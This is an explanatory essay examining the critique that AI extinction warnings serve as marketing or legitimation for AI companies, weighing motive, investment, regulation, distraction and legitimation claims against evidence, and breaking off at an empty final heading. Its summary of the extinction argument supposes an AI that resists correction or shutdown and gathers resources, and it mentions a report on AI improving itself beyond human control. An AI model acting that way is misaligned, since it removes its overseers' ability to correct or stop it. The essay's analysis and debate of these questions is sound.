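# Do warnings of AI extinction serve the AI industry? The "doom hype" critique and the evidence

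## What the critique claims

The doom-hype critique holds that warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence serve as publicity or justification for the companies building AI, whether or not the people giving the warnings intend this. The critique grew out of the oddity that AI companies warn about the technology they are building. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their chief executives have all signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and all three companies have continued to build AI.

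Industries with dangerous products have usually played down the danger. According to *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), cigarette makers responded to evidence against them by calling for more research, and the nuclear power industry always minimized the chance or the size of an accident. By contrast, Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported. The warning appeared in its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Risk factors filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of its rival SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible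 harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives the obvious public response to such warnings as "Then why are you racing to build it?", and critics see them as either hypocrisy or marketing by fear.

### The extinction argument

Most extinction warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the reasoning in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do, much as King Midas got the golden touch he asked for and then could not eat. Staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping its goals unchanged will help a system reach whatever final goal it has. A system able to improve itself might pass human ability quickly, since each improvement makes the next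 one easier. When its makers notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal and try to correct it or switch it off, it will resist, because it cannot reach its goal if it stops running. If by then it plans and persuades far better than they do, they will probably fail to stop it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that broke opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found versions of this argument in 14 chains from 12 speakers.

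Swoboda and colleagues describe another route to catastrophe, in which people misuse AI, for instance to design a lethal pathogen. This route doesn't require superintelligence, so it is less useful for advertising AI, and critics of doom hype say less about it.

People in this dispute often use the nicknames "booster" and "doomer". A booster promotes AI as a source of enormous benefit and wants it built quickly. A doomer thinks AI is likely to cause extinction. Critics coined the term "doomer", and some of the people they applied it to have adopted it. One person can sound like both in a single interview. The critique's best-known proponents, including Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and Adam Becker, are neither boosters nor doomers.

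### The two statements of 2023

Two open statements made the dispute famous. The first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was a letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Their worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter itself. A week later, Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. The total eventually passed 31,000.

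The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second statement on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did professors who study pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

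Who signed each document matters for the critique. *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) notes that executives of the major AI developers did not sign the March letter, which would have halted their work for six months. They did sign the one-sentence statement in May, which committed them to no specific action.

### Five claims that often travel together

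*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) gives an early list of what companies gain from such warnings. The paper was written to calm a feud between researchers who fear uncontrollable AI and researchers who study the harm AI already does to workers, privacy, fair treatment or the environment. It argues that talk of extinction is good publicity because it suggests that a company's technology is powerful and sophisticated. According to the paper, such talk also shifts policy in the companies' favour, helps them recruit by making the work sound important, and encourages investment. It adds that media companies profit too, because the stories are dramatic and because many people think pessimists are clever and optimists naive.

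Bristow and colleagues compiled this list of benefits largely from journalism and commentary and measured none of them. Elsewhere in the paper, they list whether AI companies gain from attention to extinction as a point of disagreement, and they recommend settling such disputes with evidence where possible.

Their list covers the effects of the warnings but not the intentions behind them. Regrouped and expanded, it gives five claims: that speakers warn in order to profit (motive), that warnings bring in money (investment), that they win favourable rules (regulation), that they draw attention away from present harms (distraction), and that they justify having these particular companies build AI (legitimation). Swoboda and colleagues offer three useful questions for testing the claims about effects: whether the supposed effect exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would do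 the damage that critics say it does.

The motive claim concerns what the speakers believe and intend. Brian Merchant made it bluntly in *Afraid of AI?* (2023), a Los Angeles Times column published within days of the pause letter. He argued that executives keep announcing their fears because "apocalyptic doomsaying" suits their marketing. As evidence he pointed to their conduct, arguing that people who truly feared their product would not attach it to a search engine that billions can use. Olson, in *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself*, draws the same inference and asks why anyone who saw even a tiny chance of wiping out civilization would build the technology at all. Altman's defence, as Merchant relates it, was that early release lets OpenAI make its mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low".

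Continuing to build AI while warning about it is weak evidence of bad faith, because someone who expects rivals to build dangerous AI anyway may join the race out of fear. Much stronger evidence would be internal messages that plan warnings as promotion, private estimates of the danger far below the public ones, or alarm that rises before each funding round and fades once it becomes awkward. Evidence against the claim would include the same fear in the speakers' writing from before they had anything to sell. It would also include costly signals, which are sacrifices that an insincere person would be unlikely to make, such as giving up a salary or holding back a profitable product. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning of extinction, he added "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Garfinkle, 2026, *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*),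 but the resignation is better evidence of his sincerity than the denial.

The investment claim can be true even if every speaker is honest. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), reads insiders' warnings as a claim that their work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Merchant's Los Angeles Times column adds two ways fear might attract customers. A scary reputation makes people curious enough to try a chatbot, and managers buy automation because they dread being the last in their trade to have it. The historian David Noble found this second pattern in the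 factories of the 1970s and 1980s. It only requires customers to think AI is powerful, so a forecast about jobs might work as well as a warning of extinction.

The claim would be stronger if investors named the danger among their reasons for buying, or if share prices or customers' willingness to pay rose after a warning when nothing else about the product had changed. It would be weaker if investors responded to revenue and new products but ignored warnings, or withdrew their money because of them. Timing alone proves little either way. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion while talk of extinction was spreading, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the talk attracted the money. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success brought in the investment and that the worry followed.

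Critics make two opposite predictions about regulation. One is that frightened legislators will pass burdensome rules that only large firms can afford to follow. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, often by shutting out smaller rivals. The other is that companies will call for rules on a hypothetical future system so that legislators leave today's products alone. The Los Angeles Times noted on the day of the May statement that social media companies such as Facebook had once asked for regulation and were then given a part in writing the laws.

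Anyone who holds both accounts can count almost any law as a win for the industry, since a strict law hurts small companies and a lax one spares large ones. To test the claim fairly, researchers would first identify which rules a company wants from its lobbying and its comments on draft bills, and then check whether warnings helped bring those rules about. If legislators cited extinction warnings while passing laws that the companies had fought, that would seriously weaken the claim. Axios reported in September 2026 that the AI labs' worst case was losing control of the politics, with both American parties rushing to slow or stop AI.

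The distraction claim assumes a fixed supply of attention. Olson observed that the 2023 extinction warnings coincided with a European Parliament vote on the AI Act, which would force OpenAI to disclose the copyrighted material in its training data. She also recounts that Google fired the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and that Microsoft and Twitter broke up their AI ethics teams. These episodes show companies getting rid of unwelcome research, but they don't show that extinction warnings helped them do it. Google fired Gebru and Mitchell well before both 2023 statements.

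Kayser-Bril offers more direct evidence. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 do not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the wording of the May statement and praising voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT also appeared between the earlier documents and her speech, and it could have changed what politicians worried about even without the open letters. The claim needs evidence that present harms get less news coverage, research funding or legislative time as talk of extinction grows. If concern about both rises together, the assumption of a fixed supply of attention is wrong.

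Legitimation is the only claim whose central reasoning a company has published itself. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith concede that the company "occupies a peculiar position" because it is building a technology it believes could be among the most dangerous in history. They call this "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. They also say commercial success is central to the mission because it pays for research on the most advanced models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. Ortutay reported that Anthropic made the same argument to prospective shareholders, presenting its share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI.

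On this reasoning, a greater danger makes a stronger case for Anthropic's sales, which is what critics object to. The reasoning depends heavily on the words "coming regardless", which are true partly because the companies compete with one another. The critics' claim gains support when officials, recruits or investors cite a company's professed worry as grounds for trusting it with the work, and loses support when audiences accept the warning and decide that nobody should do the work. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in October 2025 Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement alongside the chief executives, joined a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute counts more than 134,000 signatures on the call.

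### Intention and effect

Only the claim about motive depends on intention, since a warning can have all the other effects without anyone planning them. Serazio grants that the risks may be real but still counts the warnings as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Bristow and colleagues conclude that well-meaning academics and campaigners can end up promoting corporate interests when they talk about extinction. Kayser-Bril writes of a strategy but doubts that the executives ever secretly agreed on one. He thinks it more likely that they noticed the power of the story and pushed ahead with it. That would fall between innocence and fraud, since people can believe what they say and also say it more often because it works.

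Many common replies therefore fail to answer the claim they are aimed at. Showing that Amodei or Altman sincerely fears AI answers the charge of profiteering but leaves open whether their warnings attract capital or weaken privacy law. Nor does evidence that capital did arrive prove that anyone lied.

A warning can benefit AI companies and still be true. A firm that builds flood walls profits from warning about floods, but the river may really be rising. Unlike that firm, AI companies are, by their own account, adding to the danger they warn about. That gives the public a reason to scrutinize the solutions they propose, but the size of the risk has to be assessed separately.

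## The critics and their arguments

### Vinsel and criti-hype

The idea that frightening people about a technology can help to sell it is older than ChatGPT. In February 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, published an essay called *You're Doing It Wrong*. In it he coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" (quoted in Jacobin). A critic believes a company's exaggerated claims about its product and warns that the product is dangerous. The warning then spreads those claims to people who would have distrusted them in an advertisement.

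Meta's advertising business is an example. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* reports that the writer Cory Doctorow accuses Mark Zuckerberg of selling investors a "mind-control ray", his term for the inflated claim that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. Someone who warns that Facebook controls its users' minds repeats this claim, and an advertiser might well take the warning as a recommendation. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's essay, adds biogenetics and AI to the technologies that people call ruinous "when they're selling something". The presenters admit that Motherboard, Vice's technology desk, is often fond of criti-hype itself.

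Vinsel aimed the word at critics, especially other academics, and criticised them again in 2024. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his complaint that progressive researchers publicly deplore the harm technology does, but spend their working hours on the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet and which is hurting nobody.

People inside the industry also found the term "criti-hype" useful. In February 2023, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended the essay and explained criti-hype as work that magnifies "the imagined dangers of a new technology" (LeCun, 2023). Any company facing awkward questions about its products could adopt that definition.

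Applying Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to extinction warnings stretches its meaning. Vinsel describes a company that boasts and an independent critic who unwittingly helps it. When Altman or Amodei warns of extinction, the boast and the alarm come from the same company, so no critic needs to have been fooled. Independent pessimists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, look more like Vinsel's critics. But Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligence in the 2000s, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so he can hardly have picked up the idea from their publicity.

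### Bender and Hanna on boosters and doomers

Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna is a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, argues that AI companies publish research papers that nobody outside can properly check. One example is "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 155-page paper in which Microsoft researchers said they had found intelligence in the output of GPT-4. Bender and Hanna say that doomers cite such papers as evidence that machines may soon go rogue, and that politicians who listen to them then focus on imaginary disasters. In the summer of 2023, for instance, AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary promises, which Bender and Hanna dismiss as toothless, about "the most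 significant sources of AI risks".

Meanwhile, they argue, AI products already on sale do damage that officials could act on. These products lead police to arrest the wrong people and discriminate in housing, criminal justice and health care. Software that manages workers deprives them of wages they are owed. AI companies train their systems on the work of artists and writers without paying for it, and hire low-paid contractors to label the most toxic material so that the finished product will avoid it. Employers lay off staff and rehire them at lower rates to correct AI-written text.

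Bender and Hanna open *The AI Con* (2025) with a forum on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, held in late 2023. At the forum, the eighth of nine, he asked those present for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI causing human extinction, and for their probability of hope. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Hanna called this the wrong question, since people were already using automated systems to pick bombing targets in Gaza and to make pornographic fakes of real adults and children.

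In the same interview, Bender said it is misleading to picture boosters and doomers at opposite ends of the AI debate. She argued that both camps believe AI is a real and coherent thing, that it is coming soon and that nobody can stop it. They disagree about whether it will solve every problem or kill everyone, but she sees these as the same position "with just a different twist at the end". Listeners have more reason to believe AI is powerful when two apparent enemies agree that it is than when only the boosters say so.

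She also describes two habits of speech that make AI seem more impressive. One, which she calls "citations to the future", is to excuse a system's faults by pointing to what a later version will do, though nobody would buy a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon because next year's model might get 50. The other is to speak of software as if it acted by itself, which makes the system sound clever and hides the people responsible. A typical extinction warning does both, since it concerns a system that nobody has built yet and usually presents "AI" as the actor rather than the company that would build it.

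The claim that boosters and doomers hold the same position is only partly right. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to persuade governments to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere, which they would have no reason to do if they thought it inevitable. No frontier developer has asked for such a halt. Doomers do share the boosters' belief that the technology could be enormously powerful, but that is not a fault if the belief is correct. Supporters and opponents of atomic weapons in 1945 also agreed that one bomb could destroy a city.

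Hanna adds that the two camps often contain the same people. Her example is *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, in one of which everyone dies. She says its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, works at OpenAI, but he had left in 2024. Many people who study how to keep AI under control do work for the companies building it, as Hanna says, but he is a poor example. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticize OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

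In Chapter 6 of *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna argue that people worried about humanity's future should be working as hard as they can to cut carbon emissions. Instead, they write, there is a "mad dash towards ever-larger models" that need ever more electricity (quoted in Walters, 2025, *The ouroboros of hype*, a review of the book). This is a fair criticism of a company that warns about human extinction while burning gas to train its next model, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the training to stop.

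### Becker and technological salvation

Bender and Hanna say less about why someone would sincerely believe in both paradise and extinction. Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, wrote *More Everything Forever* (2025) largely about that question. He calls the outlook of many AI leaders the "ideology of technological salvation". In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) quotes Becker's summary of it, "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest". Aligning an AI means making it pursue what people want.

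Becker traces the ideology to several sources. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined a "Singularity", in which people build a machine cleverer than themselves, that machine designs a cleverer one, and so on until human life changes beyond recognition. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. Yudkowsky and others in the rationalist movement, an online community devoted to better reasoning, worried about whether such machines would share human interests. Longtermist philosophers, among them Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, added a moral argument. If future people matter as much as people alive today, and there could be quadrillions of them spread across the stars, then protecting that future may deserve more effort than solving today's problems. Farrell says that Ord and MacAskill see a hotter Earth as a minor setback compared with AI.

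Within this ideology, the danger of extinction makes the people who build AI seem indispensable. If AI might either abolish death or wipe out humanity, it matters most that the right people build it in the right way, and arguments about wages or emissions can wait. Becker told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that leaders who think this way are "true believers". He says their beliefs also persuade them that what is good for their businesses is good for humanity, and give them moral absolution. Farrell agrees that most people in this community are not unusually hypocritical, though he suspects that founders find criticism hard to understand when understanding it would threaten their next funding round.

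Becker's main example is climate change. Altman has proposed building a superintelligence and asking it how to solve climate change. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has said that the world will miss its climate targets anyway, so it should use more energy to reach advanced AI sooner. Becker replies that engineers already have most of the technology they need but that countries lack political agreement. He argues that a superintelligence could bring about that agreement only by taking over the world, "and we don't want that".

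Becker reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for The Atlantic under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, his friend the political scientist Dave Karpf calls the review scathing and says the book deserves it. A useful idiot serves a cause without realizing it, and a sincere pessimist could serve the AI companies in more than one way. Warnings may attract the people they are meant to deter. Yudkowsky set out to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do anything people can, before he decided it might be deadly. Transformer's *Book Review* says that his warnings about its power then proved "intoxicating" as well as alarming. Alarm about uncontrolled AI also lets OpenAI and Anthropic claim to be warding off a worse future, as Farrell puts it. Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize, even though Yudkowsky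 wants to close Altman's company.

Whether Yudkowsky and Soares are useful to AI companies today depends on what people do after reading their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Readers who apply for jobs at Anthropic help the industry, unlike those who write to a senator demanding a ban. The charge of helping the industry is easier to sustain about Yudkowsky's earlier career, when he was drawing clever young people towards the subject, than about this book.

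Becker and Karpf also criticize the quality of the book's argument. Karpf mainly complains that the book never properly defines intelligence and that its authors ask the reader to trust them. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her review for the magazine Asterisk, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent, with premises that they don't fully explain. These are good reasons to doubt the book, but they aren't evidence about who profits from it.

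In the most detailed reply to Becker, *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, the futurist David Wood (2025) says that Becker attacks weak versions of the case for worry. In Wood's account, Becker assumes that engineers would need to understand the human brain and copy it in minute detail to build a superintelligence, and then points out how little anyone knows about the brain. But engineers now train a network on data, and abilities appear that nobody specified. Becker also shows at length that exponential trends, such as the improvement of computer chips, eventually slow down. Wood answers that the shape of the curve matters less than whether progress goes far enough for AI to start designing better AI.

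Wood further objects that Becker treats safety researchers' reluctance to give an exact probability of catastrophe as a reason not to worry. He compares this with denying climate change because forecasts of warming disagree, which both men deplore. He also complains that Becker uses Bostrom's offensive statements about race and Musk's naive hopes of making Mars habitable to discredit what each man says about AI.

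Wood's criticisms are strong against the parts of the book that argue superintelligence is imaginary, but they barely affect its account of ideology. Wood gives "three cheers" to the chapters on how technology leaders overrate themselves outside their own fields.

### The critics of 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a new round of essays. Coxon had written on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Critics on the left and right responded within days. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) wrote for The Intercept that the choice between apocalypse and redemption asks the public to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.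 In *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems*, the Fox News columnist David Marcus (2026) made the same accusation, but the problems he thought were neglected included social media addiction and Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Support from both sides suggests that the distraction claim isn't just left-wing hostility to business, but the claim is weaker if writers can name whichever neglected problem they prefer.

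Kayser-Bril had made the claim that April by comparing AI companies with the tobacco industry. He traces the cigarette makers' call for more research to a meeting of executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Technology companies still use the same defence. In a March 2026 trial over whether social media is addictive by design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found a better defence, which is to talk about a catastrophe that might happen one day. He says this makes current problems look small and lets the companies add that only the makers of such powerful systems know how to control them.

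He cites Musk as a precedent. In 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a scheme for carrying passengers in high-speed capsules, to block California's plans for high-speed trains. The comparison shows that a technology that exists only in theory can be useful in a political fight. But the hyperloop was a promise of something better, which gives legislators an obvious reason to drop the alternative, whereas a threat of extinction might just as easily make them regulate harder. Meta is also a partial exception to the pattern. It builds AI on a huge scale, but its leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, and it responded to accusations in court about its products with the tobacco industry's method.

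Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, calls the practice "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*. He was provoked by "When AI builds itself", an Anthropic report about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report, with animations, warning that its F-150 pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist.

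Newport argues that the companies are behaving badly whether or not they believe their own warnings. If they believe that their products could wreck the economy or destroy the species, they should stop at once and put all their resources into stopping everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. The companies' best answer is the one in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that others would build the technology regardless and the world is safer with careful developers in the lead. Newport rejects this and tells the companies to stop posing as reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology. But he doesn't explain why the answer is wrong, and a developer who thought the race would continue without them would face a harder choice than Ford's engineers, who could fix the truck.

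Newport's remedy is in tension with Kayser-Bril's history. He wants AI companies to act like ordinary sellers of consumer products, explaining the benefits, justifying the costs and saying that they do not intend to cause existential damage. This is sensible advice if the danger is negligible, as he assures readers it is, but if the danger is appreciable, a company that followed it would be reassuring the public about a dangerous product, as cigarette makers did.

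Richard Seymour is more willing than Newport to believe the speakers. In Jacobin, he writes that he doesn't doubt Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and notes that technology people have been saying it for years. He explains why anyone would keep building the technology with the phrase "The risk is the justification": if conscientious people don't develop it with proper limits, the wicked will develop it without any. James O'Sullivan described the same two ideas earlier in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025), which calls technology leaders prophets who say that a godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. Seymour's explanation closely fits Anthropic's published reasoning, but it doesn't fit Coxon, who no longer works on the technology and so has no such work to justify.

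Seymour also attacks the extinction argument itself. He says a language model is a fixed function that runs each time somebody uses it, and has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may say that it "wants" something because this helps them predict its output. In his view, they go wrong when they treat that description as a cause and imagine that the goal will produce further goals, such as self-preservation or gathering resources. He thinks criti-hype depends on readers not noticing this shift from description to cause.

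Many popular accounts do have this gap, but the argument for danger does not require inner desires. A chess program has no wish to win, but it will still take a queen that its opponent leaves undefended. Wood similarly argues that consciousness is irrelevant and that what matters is whether a system can observe, predict, plan an intervention and learn from the result. A system that reliably acted to keep itself running would be hard to switch off whether or not anyone called that a goal.

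*Who counts as an expert?* In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball mainly asks why people took Coxon's estimate so seriously. He thinks journalists assumed that those who make a technology must know best, although Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks Silicon Valley has spent years training the public to respond this way, by promoting a legend of very clever men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand and the belief that technical progress is like a law of nature. He argues that the danger then becomes further proof of their genius. The Canadian critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also doubts that the industry can be trusted to say where its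 technology is heading. He argues that tales of rogue AI agents impress investors, while the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves.

Ball's complaint about the interviewing is persuasive. Skill at training a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting how a society would respond to one. His own article weakens his stronger claim, that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else, because it names Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, Yudkowsky and Soares, who all gave the warning from outside the industry. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

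Critics can fairly answer that academics in this field are not fully independent. Bender and Hanna complain that many academic groups depend on industry money, and Farrell cites research by Ilan Strauss and others showing that Google DeepMind's papers alone were cited more than those of the four most influential universities combined. This influence might shape what professors worry about, but most of the people giving these answers had nothing to sell, which makes it much less like a sales campaign.

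Nathalie Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, draws attention to the industry's optimistic promises. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and she says that much of its pitch rested on the claim that the industry is about to create artificial general intelligence or something beyond it. She calls the beliefs behind the pitch cult-like because they make it a moral duty to build such a machine as fast as possible, with whatever resources it takes. Three months after the sale, the company was worth more than $2 trillion. Her example suggests that investors will pay a great deal for a promise of superintelligence, but it doesn't show that a threat of extinction raises the price. Justin Hendrix, introducing a discussion in Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, says that the trillions invested in AI both require hype and cause it.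 His example also contains no warning of doom; it is Musk's prediction that AI will be smarter than all of humanity combined by about 2031.

### Are AI's abilities exaggerated?

Many of these critics believe the technology is far weaker than its makers say. If they are right, extinction warnings advertise abilities it doesn't have. In 2023 Bender and Hanna wrote in Scientific American that large language models have no understanding of what their text means, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that answers questions at random. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects similar statements from other writers, including Tyler Austin Harper, a former professor now at The Atlantic, who says language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything.

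Bender's reasoning comes from linguistics. A word has a form (its spelling and pronunciation) and a meaning (what people use it to talk about). Fluent speakers meet the two together and find them hard to separate. Bender told KQED that a language model is a system for modelling which bits of words go with which other bits in a large collection of text. It writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece. The result looks like what a person might say, and readers supply the meaning themselves. She coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for such a system, where "stochastic" means that chance plays a part.

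This may be a fair account of how the models are trained, but it predicted their abilities poorly. By the end of 2026, language models had proved mathematical statements that people had failed to prove for decades, and proof-checking software had confirmed some of the proofs step by step. Working as agents, which means using a computer to carry out a task over many steps, the models often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

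The mathematics avoids an objection that Bender and Hanna raised. When OpenAI said that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, they replied that nobody could test this while the company refused to describe the data. That secrecy doesn't matter for a theorem that nobody had ever proved, because the proof can't have been in the data. A checking program will also reject a false proof, however fluent the prose. Whether the model understands anything, in the sense of meaning or experience, remains open, but the claim that it doesn't is no longer a reason to expect it to fail.

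Critics also cite evidence that AI tools perform weakly in ordinary work. Hanna told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, about a Danish study of some 25,000 workers that found hardly any gain in productivity, partly because the tools created new tasks. She also described a change that Microsoft's coding assistant submitted to the company's own software. The assistant had added a check for an error instead of fixing its cause, and an engineer then had to coax it into writing tests. She and Bender predict in their book that AI will leave people in their jobs but make the jobs worse. The study and the anecdote both concern tools from 2025 and earlier. The productivity finding may well hold for later tools too, because an organization can own a very capable system for years before it learns to use it well.

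Becker's prediction is harder to judge. In early 2025 Altman said he expected artificial general intelligence within about four years, and Becker said it would not arrive, at least "not in a meaningful way". Those four years have not passed. Becker also said there was no science behind the industry's claims about AI, and Farrell reported in 2025 that most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that current methods would soon lead to general intelligence. The results of 2026 have made Becker's claim and those doubts harder to defend, but they don't establish that superintelligence is close, let alone that it would kill anyone.

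A critic can also both doubt the technology and fear it, since an unreliable system may be dangerous when people put it in charge of things. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable, and he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in training them.

Only some of the critics' arguments depend on the premise that AI is weak. Vinsel's term "criti-hype" requires an inflated claim, so it doesn't apply to a warning about an ability that a model really has. His advice to study technologies that are hurting people now still holds. Without the premise, Bender and Hanna's comparison of AI to a Magic 8 Ball fails, and their remark that boosters and doomers both believe in AI's power is no longer a criticism. The present harms they list don't depend on AI being weak. Some get worse as models improve, since more capable models produce more convincing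 fakes and give employers a stronger reason to lay people off. Their demand that outsiders be able to test companies' claims also becomes more urgent.

Becker's reassurance that the machine is imaginary is now much weaker. He can still argue that cutting emissions is a problem of persuasion, and point out that AI leaders have found a philosophy in which their own enrichment is a public service. Ball's advice to ask where a claim comes from applies whether or not the claim is true. Newport's argument is weakened most, because his demand that the companies stop frightening people rests on his assurance, as a computer scientist, that useful products can be built without any existential danger. If that assurance is doubtful, he is left with the other half of his dilemma, in which the companies believe in the danger and ought to stop building the technology. That is close to what Yudkowsky and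 Soares say.

The claim that warnings bring in money is less plausible for a company that can demonstrate what its models do. Serazio and Marx treat extinction as a way to make a product sound powerful, which a company with a weak product would need to do. A company whose models prove theorems and write software can show investors that work, so it has less to gain from warning them that its next model might cause human extinction.

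Seymour's point about justification, by contrast, is that as the models become more capable, Anthropic can more easily argue that careful people must be the ones to build them, and can ask for more money and political trust on that ground.

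## Whether the reasoning holds

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from, or by who gains from it, instead of by the evidence. In the example in LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a senator asks who is responsible for a crisis, and the president replies that the question is politically motivated. The president may be right about the motive but hasn't answered the question. Friesian School's *Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes why someone believes a claim from why it is true. If Sam Altman believed in the danger of extinction because the belief was good for business, that would explain his belief without showing that he was wrong.

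In 1941 C. S. Lewis described a related habit, which he called "Bulverism", of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how they came to be wrong without first showing that they are. Critics do this when they assume that superintelligence is a fantasy and ask only how the companies benefit from it. Bender, Hanna and Becker don't, because they argue separately that the technology is weak, although parts of that argument have aged badly.

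### When interest matters

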